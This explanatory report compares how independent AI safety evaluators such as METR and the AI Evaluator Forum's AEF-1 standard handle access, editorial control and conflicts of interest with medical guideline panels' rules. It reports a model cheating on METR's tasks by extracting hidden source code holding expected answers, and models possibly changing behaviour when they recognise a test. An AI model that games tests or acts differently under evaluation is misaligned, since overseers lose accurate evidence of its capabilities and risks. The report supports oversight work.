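# Governance standards for independent bodies that judge AI model safety

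## What AI evaluation bodies do, and why compare them with medical guideline panels

A third-party AI evaluation is an assessment of an AI model, or of its developer's safety practices, by an organisation outside the developer. These organisations, or evaluation bodies, run tests, read documents and sometimes interview staff. They then give a verdict, which is a conclusion about a safety question, such as whether the model could help a novice build a biological weapon or carry out AI research without human help. Evaluators should specify the verdict's scope, meaning which model and which risks it covers, and indicate how confident they are in it.

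Most of this work concerns frontier AI, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Developers test these systems too, but they also profit from releasing them, and outsiders cannot see most of the details that matter. Governments, insurers and customers therefore have reason to want an independent assessment.

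Medicine has faced a version of this problem for decades. Doctors don't have time to read every trial, so they rely on guideline panels, in which clinicians, methodologists and often patients turn the evidence into recommendations. Some of the people best qualified to serve on a panel have ties to the companies whose products it will judge, and medicine has developed rules and research on how to handle those ties. How far these apply to AI depends on how similar the work of AI evaluation bodies is to that of guideline panels.

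### From a request for access to a published verdict

Evaluators first ask the developer for access, which it can grant, narrow or refuse. The most limited kind is "black-box" access, in which evaluators send the model inputs and read its outputs. Deeper access adds the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), the model's internal workings, or training data and company documents. At the end of 2025, most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary customer, according to Brundage and colleagues. The two sides then sign a contract, usually confidential, that sets the scope of the work and who may publish what. Testing often takes days and rarely more than a few weeks. The evaluators write up their findings, the developer checks the text, and the verdict is published either in the evaluator's own report or as a few lines in the document that accompanies the model's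 release.

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, followed these steps in June 2026 with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). OpenAI supplied the finished model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement and began testing the model on its own suite of software tasks. The results are used to estimate a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

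The model cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can measure. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400). METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and was below the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-run trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

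OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. METR says there was an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and it changed no conclusion at their request. In practice, METR therefore had editorial control, the power to decide what its report says. It had no right to that control, however, because OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that drew on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

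Some evaluations involve no new tests. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, distinguishes between confirming a developer's own assessment, testing the model by independent methods, and lending the developer extra expertise. In May 2026 METR did the first of these when it reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Among other things, Anthropic had summarised a survey on model use in a way that counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement mostly on evidence that had come in after the model's release.

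A verdict of this sort falls far short of a safety certificate. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written by the British government's AI Security Institute before it took that name in February 2025, says the science was too young for certification. The spread of METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that this caution still applies, at least for that kind of measurement.

### Who does the evaluating

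Five types of body do this work or soon will:

- Nonprofit evaluators, such as METR, which lives on donations, and SecureBio, which assesses biological risks.
- Government institutes, chiefly Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
- Commercial assessors, such as Gray Swan and Haize Labs, which test how well a model's safeguards hold up under attack.
- Consortia, in which several organisations set standards or test together; eight of them founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 and issued a first shared standard, AEF-1.
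- Licensed verifiers, or independent verification organisations, for which California created a legal framework in September 2026, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* lists policy proposals that go further: a single testing entity for the whole industry, a government body that approves models before release, and evaluators embedded inside the companies. All of these would draw on a small pool of people. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred staff work full-time on safety evaluation, most of them in a handful of nonprofits and government institutes.

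### How a guideline panel reaches a recommendation

A sponsor, most often a medical society, picks a topic and appoints the panel. The panel first defines a question precise enough to answer with evidence. The question usually specifies a population, an intervention, a comparison and outcomes, the form set out in *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025). *GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) frameworks* (Alonso-Coello, Oxman and colleagues, 2016) works through an example. Patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke, have long taken warfarin, a blood thinner that requires frequent blood tests. The question is whether they should switch to a newer drug, dabigatran. The outcomes that matter are death, stroke, major bleeding, heart attack and the burden of treatment.

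The panel or a contractor then conducts a systematic review, finding and appraising the relevant studies by methods fixed in advance. The National Academies' 2009 chapter *Conflicts of Interest and Development of Clinical Practice Guidelines* gives a cost of $300,000 to $350,000 or more for a complex topic. In the dabigatran example, the review found one large trial, which randomly assigned 18,113 patients to warfarin or one of two doses of dabigatran and followed them for a median of two years.

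The panel then has to decide how far to trust the evidence, and here most of the panels described below use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). A guideline on childhood allergy, *Evidence-Based Clinical Recommendations on the Appropriateness of Prescriptions and Diagnostic Tests*, describes the mechanics. The rating starts from the study design; randomised trials start high and observational studies low. It drops by one or two levels for each serious problem of five kinds:

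- risk of bias, meaning flaws in how the studies were run;
- inconsistency, where studies disagree;
- indirectness, where the patients or outcomes differ from those in the question;
- imprecision, where the data are too thin to pin the effect down;
- publication bias, where unwelcome results never appeared.

The rating for observational evidence can also go up, for instance when the effect is very large. The final rating is high, moderate, low or very low. The rating for dabigatran was moderate, mainly because of risk of bias. It was low for patients already doing well on warfarin, because the estimate for that subgroup was also imprecise.

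A panel needs to know more than a drug's effects to decide whether to recommend it. A review of patients' preferences found that people typically valued avoiding a stroke about three times as much as avoiding a major gastrointestinal bleed, though preferences varied. Costs matter too, and whose costs count depends on the panel's point of view, so two panels can read the same trial correctly and reach different recommendations. Alonso-Coello and colleagues note that a panel acting for a health system might restrict the new drugs as poor value, while a panel thinking of an insured patient might recommend them as more convenient.

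Discussion and voting come last. The panel behind the *Saudi Clinical Practice Guideline* on low back pain met online seven times between December 2022 and May 2023. Members filled in surveys before each meeting, then tried to settle their judgments by discussion. When that failed, they required a 60% vote, and they recorded differing views. They then voted on the recommendation, and outside experts reviewed the finished guideline.

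Panels using GRADE issue either a strong or a conditional recommendation. Guyatt (2025), in *Core GRADE 7*, reserves "strong" for cases where the benefits clearly outweigh the harms and, in general, where certainty in the evidence is high or moderate. *When probiotics guidelines differ* points out that panels applying GRADE to the same evidence can still reach different conclusions, because each panel must judge how much imprecision is acceptable and how much a small benefit is worth.

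### Financial and intellectual conflicts

A financial conflict of interest is a payment, shareholding, job or funding tie that could sway a member's judgment. An intellectual conflict of interest is a prior public position, research programme or allegiance that could do the same. A cardiologist who owns shares in dabigatran's maker has a financial conflict, while one who led the dabigatran trial without being paid for it has an intellectual one. In AI, an evaluator who hopes for a job at the developer has a financial conflict. A researcher who has argued for years that models will deceive their makers has an intellectual conflict when asked whether a particular model does, and so does a colleague who has ridiculed the idea for just as long. Having a conflict is not misconduct, and many people judge well despite one.

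Whole organisations can have conflicts of interest, and these can bias a guideline long before anyone votes. The National Academies chapter warns that a society dependent on industry money may choose topics that funders like, such as how to use a product but never whether to use it. Conflicts can also bias the review of evidence. The chapter cites a 1998 study of review articles on second-hand smoke, in which 94% of the articles by authors affiliated with the tobacco industry concluded that it did no harm, compared with 13% of the rest. The gap persisted after the analysts allowed for the quality of the reviews. These figures show how biased a review of published studies can be, though tobacco is an extreme case and we can infer little from it about a doctor with a modest speaking fee.

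The usual remedy is recusal, in which the conflicted member withdraws from the discussion, the vote or both. Recusal suits financial conflicts better than conflicts rooted in a member's convictions. Members can sell their shares, but they can't shed views formed over ten years of research, and that research is often why the panel wanted them.

### What the two jobs have in common

Both fields need scarce experts whose skills tie them to industry. The National Academies chapter says that panel members with company relationships often have the expertise a guideline needs. Evaluators have equally close ties of a different kind. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access and tokens, the units developers use to measure model usage. Stan (2026), in *California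 is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that one METR investigation used $400,000 worth of tokens, on credits that OpenAI paid for.

AI evaluation bodies and medical guideline panels also both have to reach conclusions from poor evidence. Clinical trials often leave out children, older people and people with several illnesses, so panels use judgment to fill the gaps. METR did much the same when its measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol proved unreliable.

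AI evaluation bodies and medical guideline panels both have to judge how much risk is acceptable, which testing alone can't settle. In March 2026 METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". Deciding whether to tolerate that risk is the same type of problem as deciding how many bleeds to accept to prevent a stroke. Medicine is ahead here because a panel can look up what patients prefer, but METR judged GPT-5.6 Sol against a threshold that OpenAI had written.

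### Where the comparison weakens

Guideline panels and AI evaluators differ most in their access to what they judge. A guideline panel mostly judges published trials, which it can read without anyone's permission, although companies can delay or bury unfavourable results. An AI evaluator often needs the developer's permission to test a model. Of the 15 model evaluation reports that METR lists up to September 2026, 12 came out of partnerships with developers. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* says that AI safety claims rest "entirely" on evaluations by companies or by vendors they select. That is close to the truth for closed models before release, but the three reports on DeepSeek and Qwen show that it is too strong as a general claim.

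This makes medicine's lessons about membership less useful for AI evaluation. A guideline panel can drop every member with industry ties and still have the trials to review. An evaluation body whose staff have no industry ties may still have nothing to test unless a developer gives it access to a model, and if it wants access to the next model too, it has a motive to stay on good terms with that developer. Brundage and colleagues describe this pressure to soften findings. Rules on members' shareholdings are still worth having, but they do not address the organisation's own dependence on the developer.

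Secrecy weakens the lessons about transparency and dissent the most. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename. A doctor who disagrees with a guideline can argue from the same trials the panel used, but an evaluator who disagrees with a verdict may be unable to explain why in public, and an outside reviewer may be unable to check who is right. A minority statement (a published account by the members who disagree) could therefore be reduced to a record that someone objected. Medicine's lessons on disclosing financial ties still apply in full, because the need to keep a model secret doesn't justify hiding those ties.

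AI models change much faster than drugs such as dabigatran, which will be the same molecule in ten years. METR reported on three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, in under eleven months. The Saudi panel's meetings alone took about half that time. Developers also alter models after release, sometimes without notice, so a verdict can become misleading within days or weeks. Lessons from medical panels that assume time for long deliberation, outside review and scheduled updates therefore need adapting. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change, which is stricter than setting a review date.

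Evaluators also often produce the evidence they judge. METR designed the tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol, ran them, decided what counted as cheating and drew the conclusion. The decision about cheating alone changed the result from 11 hours to more than 270. GRADE works best when the people who rate a study did not run it. A strict ban on judging one's own research is sensible for a guideline panel, but it would disqualify most evaluators who do their own testing. The ban would suit confirmation work much better. In the review of Anthropic's risk report, the company had produced most of the evidence, and METR's role was roughly that of a guideline panel.

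Another difference is that a model may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. METR thought this might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Medicine has no good parallel, because patients in a trial can change their habits when they are watched, but observation alone doesn't affect a blood clot. Under GRADE, behaviour in a test that the model has recognised counts as indirect evidence about its behaviour in use. It is harder to decide how many levels to mark that evidence down, because nobody yet has a reliable way to measure how much the model changed its behaviour for the test.

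## What the written rules require of medical guideline panels

Five sets of rules cover most of the written guidance on how a guideline panel should choose its members, handle their conflicts of interest and reach decisions. Two of them address guideline writers everywhere. The Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011), written by an American expert committee, sets out eight standards. Schünemann, Al-Ansary and colleagues (2015) published nine principles on conflicts of interest for the Guidelines International Network, an association of guideline organisations. The other three each bind the panels of particular organisations. WHO (2014) is the World Health Organization's handbook for its own guidelines. NICE (2018) is the conflict policy of the body that issues guidance for Britain's National Health Service. AHA/ACC's *Relationships with Industry and Other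 Entities* (2025) sets the procedures for the joint heart guidelines of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology.

NICE last revised its policy in November 2025. The WHO handbook is still in its second edition, though WHO's *Guidelines Review Committee* page listed an update as under development in 2025. The Institute of Medicine's standards are 15 years old, and *Needs assessment for updating IOM standards for trustworthy clinical practice guidelines* argues for reassessing them.

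The five sets of rules are also not independent of one another. WHO adapted its principles for handling conflicts of interest from the Institute of Medicine's, and bases its advice on panel membership largely on expert opinion. The Institute found no studies that compared ways of making panels transparent. Agreement among the rules therefore shows what experienced guideline writers think is sensible, but not that it works. Many organisations fall short of the rules.

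### Membership

Under all the rules, a panel should include a mix of people. The Institute of Medicine wants clinicians from several specialties, experts in research methods, and people whom the guideline will affect. Its main reason is that specialists tend to favour the procedures they perform. Most panels have 10 to 20 members. According to a review that the Institute cites, a group's judgments become much less reliable below about six members and improve little above about twelve, while large groups are harder to run.

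WHO adds a methodologist, who knows how to appraise studies and turn them into recommendations but need not know much about the disease. In the meeting, the methodologist keeps bringing the group back to the evidence. WHO also says that panel members should generally not carry out the systematic review, rate the evidence or write the final document, because a separate team is less likely to let the recommendation it hopes for influence how it reads the studies.

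Patients are included for similar reasons. The Institute of Medicine cites a study of atrial fibrillation in which patients cared more about avoiding a stroke and less about avoiding a bleed than doctors did. It asks panels to include both a current or former patient and a representative of a patient organisation, at least when they set their questions and review the draft. The heart organisations require one patient or lay member on each writing committee (Otto, Rao and colleagues, *2026 Methodology Manual and Policies of the ACC/AHA Joint Committee*, 2026). Researchers who watched English panels found that individual patients spoke rarely and struggled with the technical language, so the Institute also wants panels to train patients.

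The rules are less detailed about who should choose the panel members. At WHO, a steering group of staff picks them, sometimes after an open call, and may not pick employees of WHO or other UN bodies. The heart organisations leave the choice to a standing Joint Committee, and each appoints seven of its 14 ordinary voting members. NICE has an appointment panel, which should check candidates' declarations against public records such as the drug industry's register of payments to doctors. In each case the organisation that will publish the guideline controls the appointments. WHO warns of "committee stacking", where people with one view dominate the selection and choose others who share it, which a ban on shareholdings does not prevent.

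### Conflicts of interest

According to WHO, a conflict exists whether or not it changes any decision, so the phrase "potential conflict" should be avoided. AHA/ACC prefers "relationships with industry" to avoid implying bias. That wording is partly tactful, but AHA/ACC is also the most permissive of the five about who may lead a panel.

NICE asks applicants to declare interests from the previous 12 months, and older ones if these could affect how they read the evidence. AHA/ACC covers the six months before the committee's first meeting and forbids new relevant ties until the guideline is published. A cardiologist whose consulting contract ended eight months ago would have to declare it to NICE but not to AHA/ACC. The look-back period matters less for shares, since both organisations accept that selling them ends the conflict.

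The rules differ on how large a financial interest must be before it counts. WHO doesn't require experts to report an investment worth less than $5,000, but above that amount, shares in the maker of a product under review disqualify a person from the panel. AHA/ACC calls a tie "significant" if it involves at least $5,000 of a company's value, at least 5% of its stock, or payments above 5% of the person's gross annual income. Read literally, this could let a surgeon who earns $600,000 a year take nearly $30,000 from one company without the tie counting as significant. AHA/ACC also ignores meals worth up to $250 on a single occasion from one company, or up to $1,000 in total over the reporting period. NICE sets no minimum and counts anything of monetary value. WHO concedes that no evidence supports any particular threshold and that even small gifts can change behaviour, so these figures are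 best understood as a way to limit paperwork.

**Family.** WHO bars anyone whose partner or child works for a manufacturer of a product under review. AHA/ACC counts partners, dependent children and other relatives in the same household, so it leaves out an adult daughter who works for the manufacturer but lives elsewhere. NICE also counts close friends and business partners, but usually asks only for a declaration unless a close relative could gain from the guideline.

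NICE treats an interest in a competing product like an interest in the product itself, because a panel member can profit from an unfavourable verdict on a rival's product. An employee of a rival manufacturer must leave the meeting, and NICE may also withhold the confidential papers from that employee. It is more lenient about consultants, whose fees count only if the work concerned the product or its comparator, or if the company supplies most of their income. The equivalent in AI would be an evaluator who holds shares in one developer while judging another developer's model.

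**Opinions and research.** NICE and WHO both count a clearly published opinion on the matter as a non-financial interest, but neither automatically excludes a member for having one. WHO advises its staff to consider limiting the role of anyone who wrote a key study, particularly when there are few studies. NICE tries to balance opposing views across the committee. That makes sense for opinions, since an advocate and a sceptic can check each other, but it wouldn't work for two members with shares in the same company.

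The Institute of Medicine and WHO both want members with conflicts to be a minority. AHA/ACC requires at least 51% of a writing committee to be free of relevant ties, but this is easier to meet than it looks because federally funded research doesn't count as a relevant tie. By contrast, WHO wants most members to be free of intellectual conflicts as well. NICE sets its limit for each person and should not appoint anyone whose conflicts would probably keep them out of more than half of the committee's discussions.

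Most of the rules are strictest for the chair, because the chair decides who speaks and when discussion stops. The Institute of Medicine says the chair should have no conflicts of interest. Schünemann and colleagues say the chair should have no direct financial conflict and no relevant indirect one; if that is impossible, an unconflicted co-chair should lead. NICE would reject a cardiologist who has published widely on heart failure as chair of a heart failure guideline, even if that person had never taken industry money, but it would accept a family doctor with an interest in asthma as chair of an asthma guideline. AHA/ACC allows a chair to have relevant ties as long as none is significant and none could undermine the credibility of the work. This is looser than the organisations' 2008 policy, which, according to the Institute, required the chair to be free of any conflict.

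None of these organisations lets the member concerned decide on recusal. At NICE, staff decide with the chair, and disputes can go up through two levels of management to a reference panel of two non-executive directors and a director from outside the team. At WHO, the responsible official and that official's director decide, with advice from the compliance office. AHA/ACC staff check for new ties every 90 days, and senior staff rule on those of chairs. Oddly, the AHA/ACC Joint Committee that approves the finished guideline is exempt from most of the rules. Its members must disclose their ties, but they vote on the whole document regardless of them.

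### Consensus, votes and the GRADE grid

The Institute of Medicine set no standard for how panels should reach a decision, because its committee could not think of one that would suit every group. But it concluded that formal methods, such as collecting members' opinions privately by questionnaire, generally work at least as well as informal discussion.

WHO prefers consensus, and the panel's leaders must agree before the first meeting on how decisions will be made and what will happen if consensus fails. The training slides in WHO's *Introduction to guidelines* define consensus as general agreement and give a two-thirds majority as the fallback, with the chair choosing between a show of hands and an anonymous vote. Otto and colleagues report that the heart organisations recently raised the share of a writing committee needed for approval from more than 51% to more than 75%. On a committee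 of 16, approval now takes 13 votes instead of nine, so four members can block it where it used to take eight. The higher threshold means that approved recommendations have broader support, but it also gives a small group with a shared allegiance more power to stop one.

The effect of any threshold also depends on how many members can still vote after recusals. If seven members of a 15-member panel are recused and the two-thirds rule applies to the remaining eight, six votes are enough, or 40% of the full panel. A quorum, the minimum number who must take part for a decision to count, would guard against this. NICE's conflict policy sets a quorum only for the reference panel that settles disputes about conflicts.

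A yes-or-no vote also hides how strongly members feel and which way doubters lean. The GRADE grid, which Roman Jaeschke and colleagues described in the *BMJ* in 2008, is meant to show both. Each member marks one of five positions on a proposed treatment: strongly for, weakly for, no specific recommendation, weakly against or strongly against. In the version a sepsis panel used, a recommendation needed at least half of the members on one side and fewer than 20% on the other. It counted as strong only if at least 70% had marked it as strong.

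If 12 members of a 20-person panel favour a drug, four are neutral and four are opposed, the panel makes no recommendation because 20% are against, even though 60% are in favour. If one opponent becomes neutral, the recommendation passes, but it is weak unless 14 members mark it as strong. The grid therefore distinguishes neutral votes from opposing ones, which a simple supermajority can't do. The cut-offs are conventions, like the money thresholds.

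### What goes on the record

The Institute of Medicine requires panels to make public how they developed and funded a guideline. It doesn't ask them to meet in public, because members need to be able to speak frankly.

Disclosure of interests is the best-developed part of the record. WHO won't approve a guideline unless it summarises the declared interests and how each was handled, although the original forms stay confidential. In the handbook's model entry, WHO excludes an expert with more than $5,000 of shares in the maker of an antiviral drug from all discussion of antivirals. NICE publishes a register for each committee. In its *Indicators Advisory Committee Interests Register* (2025), for instance, one member chairs a local mental health group, and the recorded action is "declare and participate". The registers name the companies that paid members but leave out the amounts, so readers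 can't tell small payments from large ones.

The rules do much less to record disagreement. WHO suggests noting minor disagreements in the remarks beneath a recommendation. It also allows anonymous votes, which make it impossible to publish how each member voted. According to the handbook, the panel can't make a decision if there is serious dissension. Under the Institute's fifth standard, as reproduced in MAGICapp's *From the 2011 IOM Report*, any differences of opinion about a recommendation should be described and explained. That is useful, but the majority can write the explanation. A minority statement written by the dissenters would go further than either provision.

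External review comes last. At WHO, five to 20 external reviewers check the final draft for errors, missing data and unclear wording. They can't change the recommendations, but if they raise major concerns, the panel should meet again to address them. Reviewers may have conflicts of interest, and WHO sometimes wants reviewers who do, such as a soft-drinks representative commenting on a guideline about sugar. Under the Institute's seventh standard, which also covers external review, panels should keep a written record of how they responded to comments and show the draft to the public before they finish it.

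### Where the rules agree and differ

The Guidelines International Network's principles are too general for a clause-by-clause comparison, but the other four can stand side by side.

| | Institute of Medicine | WHO | NICE | AHA/ACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-back | Current and planned interests | Current, planned and recent interests | 12 months | 6 months |
| Money threshold | None | $5,000 for investments | None | $5,000, 5% of stock or 5% of income for a "significant" tie |
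| Conflicted members | A minority | A minority | No one who would miss over half of discussions | At most 49% |
| Chair | No conflicts | No financial conflicts or strong views | No direct interests, on single-topic panels | No significant ties |
| Conflicted experts | Consultants or reviewers | May discuss, or must leave | Must leave, or may answer questions | Members, with no vote on affected sections |
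| Decision | No rule | Consensus, then two-thirds | Outside the conflict policy | More than 75% |

### Should conflicted experts be on the panel?

The last two columns of the table reflect a dispute. Schünemann and colleagues' first principle is that developers should make every possible effort to exclude people with direct financial conflicts or relevant indirect ones. AHA/ACC holds that experts with industry ties can improve a guideline if the ties are managed.

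The Institute of Medicine points out that a conflict of interest can bias people without their knowing it, at every stage from choosing the question to wording the recommendation. This is one reason to exclude people with conflicts, since even honest members can't correct for a bias they haven't noticed, and disclosure only tells readers that it may be there. Another reason is that doctors and patients have grounds to doubt a conflicted panel's guideline even when it is right, and a guideline that people doubt is of little use.

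People who want to keep experts with conflicts of interest have a good reply, which the Institute accepts in part. Those who know a treatment best have often helped to test it, and they may know things about how a trial was run that its published report leaves out. Some of them can't be replaced. It is also hard to exclude people consistently once conflicts include more than company money. The Institute considers doctors conflicted if they earn much of their income from a service the guideline covers, and that includes most surgeons on a panel about surgery. It therefore allows that some panels can't do their work without conflicted specialists.

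Much of the disagreement is about whether a panel can use a conflicted expert's knowledge without giving the expert a vote. It mostly can when the knowledge is factual. A trial investigator, for example, can explain why so many patients dropped out and then leave the room. The panel then decides how many bleeds are worth risking to prevent a stroke. That is largely a value judgment, on which the investigator has no special authority. This is a strong argument for taking away the expert's vote, at least where the panel has enough unconflicted members to understand what the expert tells them.

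Most of the rules end up with some version of this compromise, but the versions differ a good deal in how much influence they leave the expert:

- The Institute of Medicine would use conflicted experts as consultants and as reviewers of drafts, and generally keep them off the panel.
- NICE normally sends a member with a direct financial interest out of the room, but in exceptional cases lets that person stay to answer specific questions. It can also invite a conflicted outsider as a witness.
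- Schünemann and colleagues allow conflicted experts to discuss individual topics, but no one with a direct financial conflict should help to decide the direction or strength of a recommendation.
- WHO's handbook lets staff choose between barring a member from the decision alone and barring the member from the discussion too. The staff manual of WHO is stricter: the member must be absent and may not see the documents.
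- AHA/ACC keeps the experts on the committee and removes their vote on the sections that their ties affect.

The Institute also describes a different approach, which the American College of Chest Physicians tried. Methodologists without conflicts of interest led the work and had the final say over the evidence summaries and quality ratings, while clinical experts with conflicts helped formulate the recommendations. This keeps the experts from controlling the assessment of the trials, where bias would do the most damage, but still gives them some influence over the conclusion.

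The weakness of the compromise is that persuasion happens before the vote. The Institute of Medicine notes that a single member can sway a whole group, often by exploiting small divisions within it, and a famous specialist who speaks for half an hour may well have more effect than one vote in 15. If that is right, the AHA/ACC rule removes only the smaller part of the expert's influence, and the NICE rule, under which the expert answers questions and then leaves, is much safer. However, an expert who only answers questions can't raise one that nobody thought to ask. A written submission, which NICE suggests as another way to get clinical experience, would partly solve this problem.

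How often a panel needs such exceptions depends on the size of the field. NICE allows witnesses with conflicts of interest when a specialty has very few experts and has worked closely with industry to develop a technology. Those conditions are unusual in most of medicine, but they fairly describe frontier AI, where evaluators are few and depend on developers for access.

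## What the written rules require of AI evaluators

AI evaluators work under much newer rules than guideline panels, and they wrote most of those rules themselves. The main one is the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, founded the forum and chairs it, according to its *Governance* page. Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance, is the standard's first author, and his co-authors include Charles Foster of METR and Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio. Guideline organisations also write their own rules, but AEF-1 is still best read as the minimum that evaluators think reasonable for their own trade.

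The standard is voluntary. Transluce, METR and SecureBio adopted it early. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that the European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission, has endorsed the standard's key provisions.

### AEF-1's conditions

AEF-1 applies to each evaluation separately, so an organisation can meet it when working with one developer and fail it with the next if that developer offers worse terms.

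*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the access and resources that the standard treats as sufficient. Evaluators need at least black-box access with open-ended queries, and ideally access to the model's internal workings. They also need enough computing power to repeat tests and explore unexpected results, and enough time to be thorough.

Adan and colleagues point out that these conditions assume the evaluator already has access. They studied 12 African evaluation projects and the roles of ten national institutes in three joint tests. Evaluators who designed a test but did not control its computing, funding or model access never achieved more than partial independence. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, for example, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and Britain led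 the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. The sample is small and the researchers did the scoring themselves, but their distinction also applies to rich evaluators. They count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, but a provider's free credits as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them. By that measure, METR is partly dependent because it receives free tokens.

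Clause 2.2 requires that the "system provider", the developer of the model under test, "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The clause covers ownership and control of the evaluator's finances, but it does not forbid every payment from the developer.

**Conflicts of interest.** Clause 2.3 requires an evaluator to publish a conflict of interest policy and follow it. Clause 2.4 also requires it to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the particular evaluation. Among the detailed questions under clause 2.4, one covers equity stakes in the evaluator, including those held by a competitor of the developer, and another covers whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor.

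The evaluator answers these questions on a checklist near the end of the document and can publish the answers with its findings. The answers help readers compare reports and spot any condition that an evaluator did not meet. The checklist also makes the exact wording of each question matter a lot.

**Editorial control.** The evaluator should decide the scope of the work, the methods and how to present the results. The terms can vary a lot even with the same developer, as two METR reports from late 2026 show. For one of them, the *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the text. It made no redactions, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. Even so, a veto is hard to reconcile with AEF-1, and outsiders can't easily judge its effects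 because they never see a review that a developer has blocked.

METR had better terms for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and say whether any finding depended on the redacted material. METR published its main conclusions about risk freely. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, and this left readers with much less evidence for checking the report.

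In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum asked for stricter limits in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter about evaluators who work inside a company. The letter would allow redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. Anthropic's reason would arguably qualify as protecting intellectual property, so the time limit would make the bigger difference. The letter also goes beyond AEF-1's clause on control by asking that no frontier company own or govern an embedded evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment depend on the findings.

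### The evaluators' own policies

Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, a tie counts as a conflict if a reasonable outsider who knew of it would trust the report less. This test is broader than a list of forbidden investments because it can cover a friendship or a hoped-for job. It is also harder to apply consistently, because METR must guess how an outsider would react. METR commits to mitigating conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports. It has a firmer rule on donations, which bars it from accepting any that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct.

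Transluce does accept such donations. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated in November 2026, requires it to publish each year the share of its revenue that comes from developers and their employees. In 2025, 6% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations. None came from the companies themselves. The policy also permits paid evaluations if both sides disclose the payment, though Transluce had not carried out any by November. No funder may have editorial control or put a subject off limits.

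Two of the forum's leading members therefore treat the same money in opposite ways, and both can comply with AEF-1. METR's rule is safer, but Transluce's lets readers see how much it depends on that money, and 38% from the staff of two developers is enough to matter. The figure may also understate Transluce's ties to developers, because the policy counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for the company when they gave. A founder who left in May and donated in June would not be counted, no matter how many shares they still held.

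At a minimum, Transluce bars people from evaluating a developer's systems if they work for that developer, or if they or a spouse, partner or dependant have a significant financial interest in it. This is stricter than the AHA/ACC rule, which takes away only the person's vote. However, the policy doesn't define "significant", and automatic recusal covers only the people who carry out an evaluation. Those who oversee one must report conflicts, so a board member with a large shareholding would have to report it, and Transluce would then have to decide what to do.

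Apollo Research, best known for testing whether models deceive their users, published its rules in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It rules out pay that depends on an evaluation's outcome, takes no grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and recuses staff with a financial interest.

Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the firm they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard to achieve, since evaluators need Anthropic's permission to study its unreleased models.

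### Bak-Coleman's critique of AEF-1

In late November 2026 the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman published a blog post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, about the funders and former employers that connect the forum's members to the AI industry. People involved in the forum replied by pointing him to AEF-1. He read it but was not reassured, and on 3 December he published a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). In it he complains that the standard runs to about 19 pages and 39 references but ignores the existing literature on conflicts of interest.

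Bak-Coleman illustrates the gaps with an invented company that a brother and sister founded and their father invested in. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. He also fears losing future access if his report is harsh. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of this.

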